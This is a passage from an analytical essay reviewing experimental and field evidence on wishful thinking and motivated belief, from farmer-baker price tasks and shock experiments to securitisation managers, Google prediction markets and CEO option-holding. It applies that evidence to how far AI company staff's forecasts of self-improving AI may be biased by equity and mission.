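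The gap grew from £206 when the largest possible bonus was £1 to £461 at £2 and £662 at £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the data clearly contradict the predicted fall (p = 0.006). Mayraz suggests that a larger bonus may have led more students to study the charts, and only a student who thinks about the price can form a biased opinion of it.

As both models predict, the gap was larger on the six charts about which students felt least confident (£579) than on the other six (£200). It was also larger among students who said that market prices can be predicted to a significant extent (£587) than among the rest (£201). With so few students this second difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but it is some evidence against the explanation that students who thought the task was impossible just typed the number they would have liked.

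Mayraz never published the study in a journal, and an attempt to reproduce its result failed. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a similar task online with 181 people, including a neutral group with no role. Their bakers forecast prices $427 higher than their farmers did, the reverse of what Mayraz found. Compared with the neutral group, both farmers and bakers expected prices that would be worse for them.

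It is hard to know how much weight to give this failure. Huseynov and colleagues describe paying $8 for taking part and $10 for a forecast within $50 of the true price. If they did not also pay out the profits, their farmers had no financial stake in a high price. That would explain the lack of wishful thinking but not the pessimism. They also report standard errors of zero for their regression's main comparison, which suggests a mistake in the analysis. So there is one fairly clean positive result with students and one less clean result that contradicts it.

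### Fear of a shock or a loss

The strongest evidence of wishful thinking comes from experiments in which people had something to fear. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five such experiments with 1,714 participants. In one, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, and in other rounds a right tilt did.

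The participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, so they could earn the most by answering correctly. But a person who wanted to believe that no shock was coming would tend to see the safe tilt. Engelmann and colleagues therefore measured wishful thinking as how much more accurate participants were on safe patterns than on threatening ones. Each person saw both kinds of pattern, so differences in eyesight or temperament between groups could not produce the result.

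The other experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points less accurate participants were on the unwelcome pattern.

| What participants judged | Participants | What they stood to lose | Reward for accuracy | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | 60 | Mild electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
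| Tilt of one patch | 221 | £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Main colour of 100 dots | 407 | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | £0.50 | £1 | about 14 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | A gain of £0.50 | £1 | about −5 |

On average across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing gives 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third. In the shock experiment, participants also rated their confidence, which shifted about as much as their answers did. This suggests they believed what they reported.

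Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to other situations because they vary so much from task to task. They suspect the effect was small in the shock experiment because the recruitment notice mentioned shocks, so people who minded them stayed away. Randomisation does not remove this kind of sorting. It makes the comparison fair among the people who took part, but they may still be unusual.

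When the possible loss rose from 10 pence to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but their wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Wishful thinking seems to be a fairly stable trait, since participants' levels in one half of the rounds had a correlation of about 0.5 with their levels in the other half. A minority consistently erred in the pessimistic direction.

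### Whether paying for accuracy helps

In the first three of these experiments, large rewards for accuracy did not stop people from deceiving themselves, which is evidence against the idea that they do so only when mistakes cost them little. With losses at stake in the one-patch task, wishful thinking was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Participants took longer over their answers and said they concentrated more when the reward was larger, so they had noticed it. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking about a threatening pattern cost participants an average of 87 pence in the high-reward rounds, or about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them.

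Trying harder did not help in these tasks because the patch vanished and participants could not keep looking at it. In the dot task, by contrast, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and they could count them. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, against 73% for those who never did, and the wishful thinking that remained among those who always counted was too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger reward reduced wishful thinking.

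Participants weren't assigned to count the dots, so those who did may differ from the others in many ways. Still, the finding fits the other results. In every experiment, wishful thinking was greater when the pattern was harder to identify. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh what they stand to lose by deceiving themselves. People seem to deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, and a reward reduces this only if it leads them to get better evidence.

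The earlier studies they review mostly found the same. Rewards of up to $50 did not correct American football fans' excessive optimism about their own team, and rewards also failed to correct people's optimism about adverse events in their own lives. In one study, however, rewards reduced people's tendency to forget unwelcome information, perhaps because people can search their memories harder.

In the example of the option holder, a precise definition and a published score together reduced her bias. The experiments suggest that the definition helps more than the score, because it removes ambiguity, while the score mainly makes the consequences of errors worse.

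### Good financial news

Most experiments about pleasant prospects have found much less bias. Some give people a series of clues about their chance of winning a prize and test whether good news moves their estimates more than equally informative bad news. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Barron (2021) found no such difference, and Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. They also cite a 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Krizan and Windschitl, in which people tended to predict the outcome they wanted but did not assign it a higher probability. Similarly, an AI researcher who hopes AI will do all of AI research by 2028 might answer "yes" when asked whether it will, but give an unbiased probability.

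To test whether losses affect wishful thinking differently from gains, Engelmann and colleagues described the same prospects differently to two groups of 300. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a particular tilt appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a particular tilt appeared. Both could expect to finish with about £8. The group facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, whereas the group facing gains was about 5 points too pessimistic.

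The pessimism may partly reflect what people report rather than what they believe. Someone may say she didn't see the winning pattern so that she can collect the accuracy reward as consolation if she doesn't get the gain. Consistent with this, the pessimism was small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, who have less use for consolation. Huseynov and colleagues found something similar in their online experiment, where only the risk-tolerant farmers were optimistic about prices.

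These results undermine the simplest version of the worry about equity, in which people overestimate their chance of getting rich because it is pleasant to imagine. But while options are only a possible gain to a new employee, a few years later she may have millions of dollars on paper and think of that money as hers. A fall in the share price would then feel like a loss, and she would be more like the people who started with £16. Nobody has tested whether staff see their shares this way.

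### Commissions on advice

An adviser who earns a commission has an interest in both what she tells other people and what she believes. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) separated the two by varying when advisers learned about the commission. The study had more than 2,000 participants, according to *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*, an RIA Intel article for financial advisers.

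The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment blog, describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and also said which they would choose for themselves. In the "before" condition, advisers first learned that they would earn a bonus for recommending investment A, then judged which investment suited the client better and made their recommendation. In the "after" condition, they judged the investments before learning about the bonus.

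Gneezy and colleagues told some advisers about a bonus before they evaluated the investments and others afterwards. All of them knew about it by the time they made a recommendation, so they had the same reason to lie. Those who learned about it first were more likely to give biased advice, so greed can't be the only cause. Learning about it first also changed their own beliefs and preferences about the investments. It seems to be harder for advisers to persuade themselves that the investment with the bonus is better once they have judged the investments privately.

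The bias persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification for choosing the investment that paid them, but it disappeared when Gneezy and colleagues removed every justification. This matches Kunda's claim that people need a respectable case. Two members of the team later studied which order advisers choose for themselves, because some people may want to limit their own room for self-deception.

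Discouragingly, new employees at AI companies are all in the "before" condition, because they learn about their equity when they receive the job offer, before they see any of the company's internal results.

### Taking a side and arguing for it

A person can also acquire an interest by taking on a role. The best-known example is a set of bargaining experiments by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), which Mayraz summarises. Each participant played either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted how much the judge would award the plaintiff. Both sides read the same case materials and earned money for accurate predictions, but the plaintiffs predicted significantly higher awards than the defendants did. Because each side expected to do well in court, some pairs failed to reach a settlement that would have left both better off.

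Mayraz doubts that this demonstrates wishful thinking. The participants also had to argue their side, so they may have read the file for points they could use and then based their predictions on the parts they remembered best. In his view, preparing to argue for a large award could be enough to make a plaintiff predict one, even if she did not wish for it.

Wishing and preparing to argue both lead to sincere forecasts that favour the speaker's side, so the difference matters little to someone deciding how far to trust an AI company's forecasts. It does matter for predicting who will be biased. If wishing is the cause, everyone with equity is at risk. If preparing to argue is the cause, the people most at risk are executives who present the company to investors and recruiters who sell it to candidates, and an engineer with the same number of shares who never has to argue for the company's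 future would be at less risk. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, a randomly assigned side had more effect if people learned it before they read the evidence, which suggests that preparing to argue causes some of the bias.

Debating competitions are even closer to fundraising. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debaters who had to defend positions assigned to them. The debaters did not choose sides they already agreed with, as an AI executive might have chosen a company. Higher rewards for accuracy had no detectable effect on how far the debaters persuaded themselves, according to Engelmann and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers. They found the same in their experiments with shocks and losses. In earlier work, Schwardmann and van der Weele found that the wish to be persuasive can lead people to deceive themselves.

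A debater defends her position briefly, in front of an audience that knows she did not choose it. An executive raising money makes the same case for months to people who will hold him to it, and his company spends according to what he told them. He seems likely to persuade himself at least as much as a debater does, though no experiment has followed anyone through a fundraising campaign.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

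The most obvious difference is the amount of money. Mayraz's farmers could earn at most £12 from the wheat price, whereas the average Anthropic employee held about $44 million in equity at the listing price. Both models that Mayraz tested imply that bias grows in proportion to the stake. That cannot be true over such a range, because a stake a million times as large would push beliefs past any possible price. His own test of this was too small to be conclusive, since only 26 students took part in the sessions with half as much at stake. The gap was £254 in those sessions and £420 in the others. Engelmann and colleagues found that making the loss fifty times as large hardly mattered.

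If having a stake matters more than its size, an administrator with a modest grant of shares could be about as biased as a co-founder, and a founder who gives away 80% of his shares might be no less biased than before. But £5 is still a small amount, and comparing it with a stake one-fiftieth the size may be a poor guide to what happens with millions of dollars.

The £390 gap between farmers and bakers was about half a standard deviation of the students' average forecasts, judging from the standard error that Mayraz reports. If AI researchers' forecast dates have a standard deviation of four years, a bias of the same relative size would put two groups with opposite stakes roughly two years apart. Staff would then forecast dates perhaps one year earlier than people with no stake, if both groups lean equally far in their own direction. A one-year bias would matter to an investor, but it would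 explain only a small part of the difference if staff expected full automation of AI research by 2028 and academics expected it by 2040. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't support dismissing staff forecasts wholesale, unless the bias is much larger in companies than it was in the Oxford experiment.

The bias could be larger among AI company staff than in the experiments, because staff live with their stakes for years, whereas the shock experiment took about an hour. Over several years, an employee can forget unwelcome results and be reassured by colleagues who own the same shares, neither of which could happen to a student alone at a screen. But she may also get used to being rich on paper and stop thinking about it, which could weaken the bias. Time had no consistent effect within the experiments. Wishful thinking about shocks was more than twice as strong in the first half of the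 session as in the second, although this may be chance, while wishful thinking about losses in the eight-patch task grew over the rounds.

AI staff also know far more about their subject than students know about wheat. The closest thing to a test with experts is another experiment by Huseynov and colleagues, who asked cattle producers, as either buyers or sellers, to predict the market price of bulls from videos. A prediction within $500 of the true price earned $10. The producers were optimistic despite their experience of the trade, but their optimism disappeared when they also received standard measures of each bull's breeding value.

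That result, like the one with the dots, suggests that good information limits bias more reliably than expertise does. AI staff have more information than anyone else, including results from unreleased models, but it bears less directly on when AI will do all of AI research than a breeding measure does on a bull's price. Years of cattle sales have shown how much the breeding measure is worth, and there is no comparable record linking the share of code that Claude writes to the date when AI will do all of AI research. Staff therefore know a great deal about how the systems perform today, but they still have to estimate that date from unclear evidence, like a student looking at one of the harder charts.

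The students also learned their earnings at the end of the session, whereas a forecast for 2032 cannot be checked for years. Experiments cannot reproduce that delay, but they show that people are most biased when the evidence is ambiguous, and that rewards for accuracy do little to reduce the bias when extra effort cannot make the evidence clearer. Both conditions seem to apply to forecasts of when AI will be able to improve itself. An employee could spend a month studying the question and still be unable to rule out either 2029 or 2040.

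In the experiments on fear, people misjudged threatening patterns much more consistently than promising ones. Staff with large paper fortunes might fear a slowdown and so underrate the signs of one, which would make their forecasts too early. But an employee who thinks rapid self-improvement could be catastrophic has more to fear from that than from a slowdown. Wishful thinking would then lead her to believe that it is further off, or that her company can control it. On this evidence, reassuring statements by AI staff about safety deserve at least as much suspicion as their early forecasts.

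Random assignment leaves out the fact that people in companies choose their stakes. In the experiments on gains, pessimism was weak or absent among people who like risk, and the risk-tolerant farmers were optimistic. People who give up a secure salary for options in a young company probably like risk more than most. Huseynov and colleagues similarly conjecture that farming may attract risk-seekers, who are then more prone to optimism. If the same is true of AI companies, experiments on ordinary volunteers will understate how much the prospect of getting rich affects the people who hold the options.

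## Field records from finance, start-ups and technology firms

Unlike the experiments, records from finance and industry cover people who hold large stakes for years in employers they chose. But many of these records contain only what people told clients, bosses or investors. For example, start-ups that merge with a SPAC (a listed shell company that raises money to buy a business) often show investors sales projections. If sales fall far short, the founder may have believed the projection or may only have thought it would help the deal. What people did with their own money when they had nobody to persuade is better evidence of what they believed.

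### Securitisation managers and their own homes

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, which is called securitisation. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people concluded that the managers who traded these securities had seen the crash coming and carried on because it was profitable for them. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether the managers had seen it coming by looking at their own homes.

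A manager whose bonus depended on mortgage securities might have been lying when he praised them to clients. His bonus did not depend on buying a second home, so if he privately expected a crash, he had good reason to sell his spare property, or at least not to buy more. His house purchases therefore give some idea of what he believed about the market, which his sales talk does not.

Cheng and colleagues chose 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the securitisation industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and the sample deliberately over-represented firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers. The researchers used public records to find which homes each manager owned and when he bought and sold them. The first comparison group was 400 analysts who covered the shares of large companies other than homebuilders.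 They worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom, so they help to rule out the explanation that people in finance had more money to spend. The second group was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

The figures show no sign that the managers saw the crash coming. If they had, they should have sold more homes than the other groups in 2004–2006 and bought fewer, earned more on housing over the decade, and, expecting their bonuses to shrink, bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. The first two rows are averages of the yearly rates.

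| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or more expensive homes bought, per 100 owners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 owners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

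The managers' buying stood out most in 2005, when they made about 12 such purchases per 100 owners, compared with 7 among the analysts. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the managers and the lawyers could be. Adjusted for age, the managers' return over the decade was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and 2.7 points of that shortfall came from homes they bought and sold after the start of 2000. Overall, there is strong evidence that the managers were no more cautious than people without their inside knowledge, but weaker evidence that they were more optimistic.

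Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had protected themselves in other, less obvious ways. The managers borrowed about 80% of the purchase price, much like the other groups, and did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting owner's other assets. In Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, the managers' buying exceeded the analysts' by even more. Many managers who had bought in 2004–2006 sold in 2007 and 2008, especially those who had lost their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

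Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued the securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Compared with keeping the homes they started with, the issuers' staff lost about 6 percentage points more on their purchases and sales than the investors' staff did. This would be expected if people who had to argue for housing every day had persuaded themselves. Staff at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse on their own homes than staff at the firms that held up best, which fits Bénabou's model of denial spreading through an organisation. But people chose these jobs, so those already keen on housing may have gone to the issuers and to the firms that bet most heavily on it.

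Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, although such bets were difficult and expensive. The home purchases also show what the managers believed but not why they believed it. Bad incentives could have distorted their beliefs, but they could also have made an honest mistake, since even someone who weighed all the available information properly might have missed the bubble.

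In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real-estate lawyers, who knew the property market but worked outside securitisation, did better with their own homes than securitisation managers. This suggests that people could have done better, but it deserves only modest weight because the main text of the published article does not include the comparison.

Hindsight also limits how far the study generalises. Researchers studied housing this way because the market crashed. If prices had kept rising, the same purchases would have looked like insiders' foresight. The study shows that insiders can be sincerely wrong about their own industry and lose money as a result, but not how often this happens.

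### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies have asked their staff to bet on the company's future. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic-materials company. Cowgill had helped set up Google's markets while he worked there and later received financial support from the company, so he had an interest in how well they performed.

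Google employees traded securities that each paid one unit of play money if an event happened, such as the launch of a chat feature in Gmail by the end of the quarter. A price of 0.70 meant that traders collectively put the chance of a launch at roughly 70%. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,465 employees made about 70,000 trades, many of them on the company's quarterly goals. Traders exchanged their winnings for raffle tickets, with prizes totaling $10,000 a quarter, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

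Employees overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for Google. On average, a security on the best outcome was priced about 10 percentage points too high, and one on the worst outcome about 10 points too low. The error was largest for project deadlines, at about 24 points. By these estimates, projects that traders gave a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products or about their quality, and they were too pessimistic about outside news.

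The pattern at the other companies is similar but less certain. Koch's markets covered events its staff could not control, such as commodity prices and unemployment, and showed no general optimism. At Ford, employees overrated new car features that had only lukewarm support. But an optimistic bet there always meant buying a security, so the bias could partly reflect a preference for buying over selling. The abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

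Google showed the prediction market prices on its intranet home page, and some employees may have pushed up the price of their own project to impress their managers, whatever they believed about its prospects. The link with Google's share price suggests instead that the optimism was sincere. When the shares rose by 2%, a fairly typical daily move, securities on good outcomes were overpriced by an extra 3 to 4 points the next day, and the effect was gone a day later. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) had already reported greater optimism on days when the shares were rising.

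Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the traders' prices with what eventually happened and found that the rises made the forecasts worse. If good news about the company had raised both its share price and its odds of meeting its goals, the traders' higher prices would have been justified. Employees also had no more reason to flatter their managers on the day after the share price rose. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to "mood swings" across the company. The share price had no clear effect on the same day, which is puzzling.

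AI companies with listed shares could run the same test. If staff predicted earlier dates for self-improving AI on days after the share price had risen, sorting could not explain the shift, because the same people would be working there from one day to the next. The researchers would need to exclude days when real news about AI moved the share price.

Recently hired employees were also more optimistic than their colleagues. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they mistook the company's goals for forecasts, even though Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. The newcomers' optimism does not fit easily with the idea that bias grows with wealth, because people hired before Google listed its shares in 2004 had presumably gained much more from their equity. Those employees' experience may have outweighed their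 larger stake, or a stake in the whole company may matter little when people bet on a single project.

Trading also varied with people's positions in the company. Friends of those working on a project traded optimistically about it. The project's own staff seemed to do the same, but they made too few trades to be sure. Software engineers in general earned returns about 9 percentage points higher than other staff, partly because they bet against the market's mistakes. The people to ask about a project therefore seem to be those who understand the work but aren't doing it. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that people who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike, which could reflect shared mistakes as easily as useful information.

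Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that the optimism bias in Google's markets began at about 21 points and had disappeared by September 2007. Experienced and successful traders bet against the bias and profited, while traders who lost money were less likely to return the next quarter. Both processes depended on the markets settling every few months.

Even with these biases, the markets were more accurate than the companies' own forecasters. Accuracy is usually measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared forecasting mistakes, which penalises large mistakes heavily. At Ford, the market's error in forecasting weekly sales of six models was about 26% lower than the experts', but this comparison covers only 13 weeks and the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). At Google, the markets' error was 27% lower than that of forecasts derived from ranges that product managers had chosen for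 the markets. At Koch, it was 8–9% lower than that of similar expert benchmarks. Experts probably take less care when choosing ranges than when making a formal forecast, which would make them easier to beat.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a prediction market after it predicted trouble for a project. The managers may have been avoiding bad news, as Bénabou and Tirole would expect. They may also have wanted to keep staff motivated, or to stop the market from creating inside information that would restrict trading in the company's shares. The *Asterisk* magazine article "The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google" describes the record of corporate prediction markets as mixed.

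### Chief executives who hold on to their options

The best-known evidence of what chief executives believe about their own companies comes from their stock options. An executive's salary, reputation and shares all depend on one company, so a prudent executive should exercise valuable options well before they expire and spread the money across other investments. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, therefore classified chief executives of Forbes 500 companies as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their own company. Executives who keep their options until the last day are betting their own money that the shares will keep rising. On average, they have earned no more than they would have by exercising earlier and buying an S&P 500 index fund.

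According to Malmendier and Tate, an overconfident chief executive overestimates what his projects will earn and thinks that outside investors undervalue the company. He therefore invests too much when the company has plenty of its own cash, and cuts back when he would have to raise money outside. Consistent with this, company records showed that investment followed cash flow more closely under executives who had held on to their stock options. In a later study, *Who Makes Acquisitions* (2007), Malmendier and Tate found that a company's odds of buying another were 65% higher if its chief executive was overconfident.

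Holding options is a less clear sign of belief than buying a house. An executive may keep them out of loyalty, to reassure investors, because he likes risk, or because he has poor judgement about when to exercise them. Cheng and colleagues chose to study homes partly because loyalty affects how people trade their own company's shares. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) tested option-holding as a measure of overconfidence against detailed assessments of executives. Executives who kept their options had lower general ability, but they also had many of the other traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence. Measures based on executives' earnings forecasts gave similar results, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the options measure does capture overconfidence.

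The evidence shows that people often keep a strong belief in their own company despite a large personal risk. AI company staff who keep their shares may therefore be sincere, but holding them is not a sign that they are right. The evidence does not show that the options caused the executives' optimism. An executive may have been overconfident before he received any, and his confidence may have helped him get the job.

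Under this theory, a chief executive who was sure that self-improving AI was two years away should think that investors were paying too little for new shares, and should be reluctant to sell them. Anthropic sold more than $80 billion of shares in its listing, but this is weak evidence of what its executives believe. The company had enormous computing bills to pay, and even a convinced believer might accept a low price rather than fall behind rivals.

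### Optimists who choose equity

Critics of AI companies sometimes argue that talk of rapid progress helps the companies pay staff in shares. A recruit who expects AI to transform the economy within three years will value the shares highly, so the company can offer her less cash. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer (2005) and Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter (2007) for the general idea that employees' optimism can reduce what a firm has to pay them.

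Suppose a company offers recruits a choice between $100,000 in salary and 2,000 options with an exercise price of $83. As in the earlier example, the shares will reach $300 if self-improvement comes soon and $60 if it does not, so the options will pay either $434,000 or nothing. Ignoring risk and delay, a recruit who puts the chance of self-improvement coming soon at 10% values the options at $43,400 and takes the salary. A recruit who puts it at 30% values them at $130,200 and takes the options, as would anyone who puts it above about 23%. If the correct figure is 10%, the company has replaced $100,000 of salary with options worth $43,400 for each recruit who takes them.

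Sorting of this kind can leave a company with badly biased forecasts even if none of its staff have deceived themselves. Suppose that many researchers estimate when self-improving AI will arrive, and the evidence supports 2036. Each makes honest mistakes, so their forecasts scatter around 2036 with a standard deviation of four years. If only those who expect it before 2032 go to work for AI companies, about one researcher in six will join, and the average forecast among them will be 2030.

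That six-year error is much larger than the error of about a year that the wheat-price experiment suggests wishful thinking would cause. The employees' honest reasoning does not make the companies' forecasts more useful to people who have to rely on them, but it does change the remedy. Asking researchers who turned the jobs down for their forecasts would help correct this kind of bias, while taking away employees' shares would not.

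It is harder to establish whether optimism about AI makes people accept equity. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite two studies from other kinds of work. In Larkin and Leider (2012), overconfident employees chose pay schemes whose rewards rose more steeply at the top, and in Hoffman (2011), overconfident truck drivers chose more training. In both cases, this overconfidence saved their employers money. Stock options also reward unusually good outcomes, so the first result supports the critics' claim by analogy. The optimism of Google's new hires also fits the claim, but inexperience explains it at least as well.

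Anthropic offered equity on top of salary, at least for an administrator's job it advertised in 2024, so recruits may have had little say over the mix of cash and shares. Any sorting would then have happened when they chose between employers. Firms also give equity to keep staff from leaving, and young firms may do so because they are short of cash, so paying in shares does not by itself show that a company is exploiting optimists. The critics' claim is plausible but unproven. A company could test it by asking recruits for their AI forecasts before making an offer, then letting them choose how much of their pay to take in equity.

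### Founders' forecasts of their own sales

Founders raising money have a reason to sound optimistic in public. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected forecasts in a setting without investors. They worked with a large American payments company to survey 6,594 businesses up to ten times between 2019 and 2024. About 94% of the answers came from a founder or the current chief executive. Respondents predicted the sales their business would process through the payments company over the next three months, and earned a bonus if the prediction was within 10% of the true figure. The payments company's records showed the true figure, so founders could not hide a bad forecast by misreporting their sales.

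Only 18% of the forecasts were close enough to earn the bonus, and on average the forecasts were 16% too high. Founders were also overconfident, as the probabilities they gave for different outcomes implied about half the true variance. Some businesses were consistently too optimistic and others consistently too pessimistic. Among those that answered at least eight surveys, these lasting differences accounted for more than 30% of the errors. Bloom and colleagues also asked economists to guess the results, and the economists expected only about half as much inaccuracy and bias.

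Four randomised trials tested possible remedies:

| What the founders received | Effect on forecasts in the same survey |
|---|---|
| A dashboard of their own recent sales | Less bias and overconfidence, and about 2 percentage points more forecasts within 10% |
| A larger bonus, up to $400 | About three-quarters less average optimism at the highest bonus, but only 0.9 points more accurate forecasts per extra $100 |
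| Practice on up to ten hypothetical businesses | No measurable effect |
| Prompts to consider different scenarios before forecasting | No measurable effect |

None of the improvements lasted into later surveys. Money reduced optimism surprisingly strongly, given that large rewards hardly affected wishful thinking in the experiments with flashing patterns. The founders could look up their past sales, just as some participants could count the dots, which may explain the difference. Or unpaid founders may have been giving their hopes or targets. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners are aware of some of their optimism and may keep it up deliberately to motivate themselves, their employees or investors. Such optimism is not sincere bias, because the founder could have given a more accurate answer all along. Some of the optimism in AI executives' interviews might likewise disappear if they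 had to bet on their predicted dates.

Most of the remaining error was inaccuracy that varied from one business to the next rather than general optimism, so a founder can be badly wrong without being swayed by investors. The businesses were also small, averaging six employees. Only 7% of American firms with fewer than ten employees have professional sales forecasters, compared with 45% of firms with 500 or more, and studies of large firms have found only moderate overconfidence. An AI company with thousands of staff probably forecasts next quarter's revenue much better than the founders did, but that expertise is of little help in forecasting when AI will take over research.

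### How AI companies compare

AI researchers are in much the same position as the project teams at Google, because they are forecasting the results of their own and their colleagues' work. Google's staff were most biased when making this kind of forecast. They were 24 points too optimistic about deadlines no more than a few months away, even though they had far less money at stake than Anthropic's staff do. Researchers who try to automate their own work may similarly underestimate how long the last difficult parts will take, whether or not they own shares.

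AI companies lack the regular feedback that removed the bias at Google. A forecast that self-improving AI will arrive in 2028 can't be checked next quarter, so researchers who doubt it cannot profit from their doubts, and those who are wrong have no reason to leave the discussion. Feedback alone might not be enough. The founders could see their sales every three months, and their forecasts still did not improve. At Google, better traders could outbid the optimists, whereas a founder who forecasts badly stays in charge. The leaders of an AI company are more like the founders, and their forecasts set its spending plans.

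A company could still run prediction markets on smaller questions that settle quickly, such as whether an AI system will complete a certain experiment without human help by the end of March. If staff were consistently too optimistic about these, outsiders would have a reason to adjust the staff's long-range forecasts to later dates. The record would be only a rough guide, since skill at forecasting the next three months may not carry over to the next ten years.

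Among these cases, the securitisation managers' financial stakes most closely match those of AI staff. The managers had detailed information, large bonuses and colleagues who profited from the same boom, and they still misjudged the housing market. But their interests all favoured believing that housing was safe, whereas AI staff who hold equity and also fear the technology have interests on both sides. Mortgage traders knew a great deal about loans but had no special knowledge of when house prices would turn. AI researchers see new systems months before anyone else, so the early dates they forecast may owe more to what they know.

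It is also harder to infer what AI researchers believe from what they do with their own money. The managers' homes were good evidence because the managers worked on housing and also bought it for themselves, separately from their jobs. AI researchers have no equivalent purchase. Their retirement savings would be ambiguous, because a researcher who expects AI to make everyone rich has a reason to save less, while one who expects it to take his job has a reason to save more. Two researchers who firmly hold the same 2028 forecast could therefore make opposite choices.

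## Studies of people committed to a mission

The securitisation managers and chief executives all had money at stake, but many AI researchers are also committed to a cause. Studies of people who earn little or nothing from the conclusions they favour, such as aid officials and voters, help show how that commitment affects judgement.

### Aid officials and good news

Aid officials want their programmes to work but own no shares in them. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, two-fifths worked for aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

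Participants imagined a programme, such as cash payments to families, in a place where 90% of children already went to school. They said how likely they thought various increases in enrolment were, looked at the results of two hypothetical studies, and then gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville chose at random whether the studies included a result better or worse than the participant had expected. They then calculated how much weight the participant gave to the new evidence:

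k = (new estimate − old estimate) / (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expected a rise of 2 percentage points, saw a result of 4 and then expected 3 has a k of 0.5. Someone who ignored the studies has a k of 0.

A person with no preference should give good and bad news about the same weight. With extreme answers excluded, the weight, k, was 0.17 higher for good news. In a simulation based on these results, a typical participant who read six studies would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, whereas someone who weighed the same studies correctly would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. But the answers were noisy, and only 55% gave a k between 0 and 1. Among those, the difference between good and bad news shrank to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

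Commitment to aid does not seem to be why people gave more weight to good news. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who knew less about aid programmes and presumably cared less about them, did the same. Vivalt and Coville also found no significant difference in this bias between policymakers, agency staff and researchers, although they could have missed a small one.

The three professions did differ before they saw any studies. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of their estimates, even though they knew less about the programmes. The policymakers' estimates were similar to the results of 36 real studies of cash payments, while the researchers' estimates were lower. Published studies may exaggerate the benefits, but this comparison is a reason not to assume that the people most hopeful about their own work are the most biased. AI company staff could likewise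 expect faster progress than academics do and be closer to the truth.

### Reading data that contradict a conviction

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people misread numbers that contradict their politics. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional experiment.

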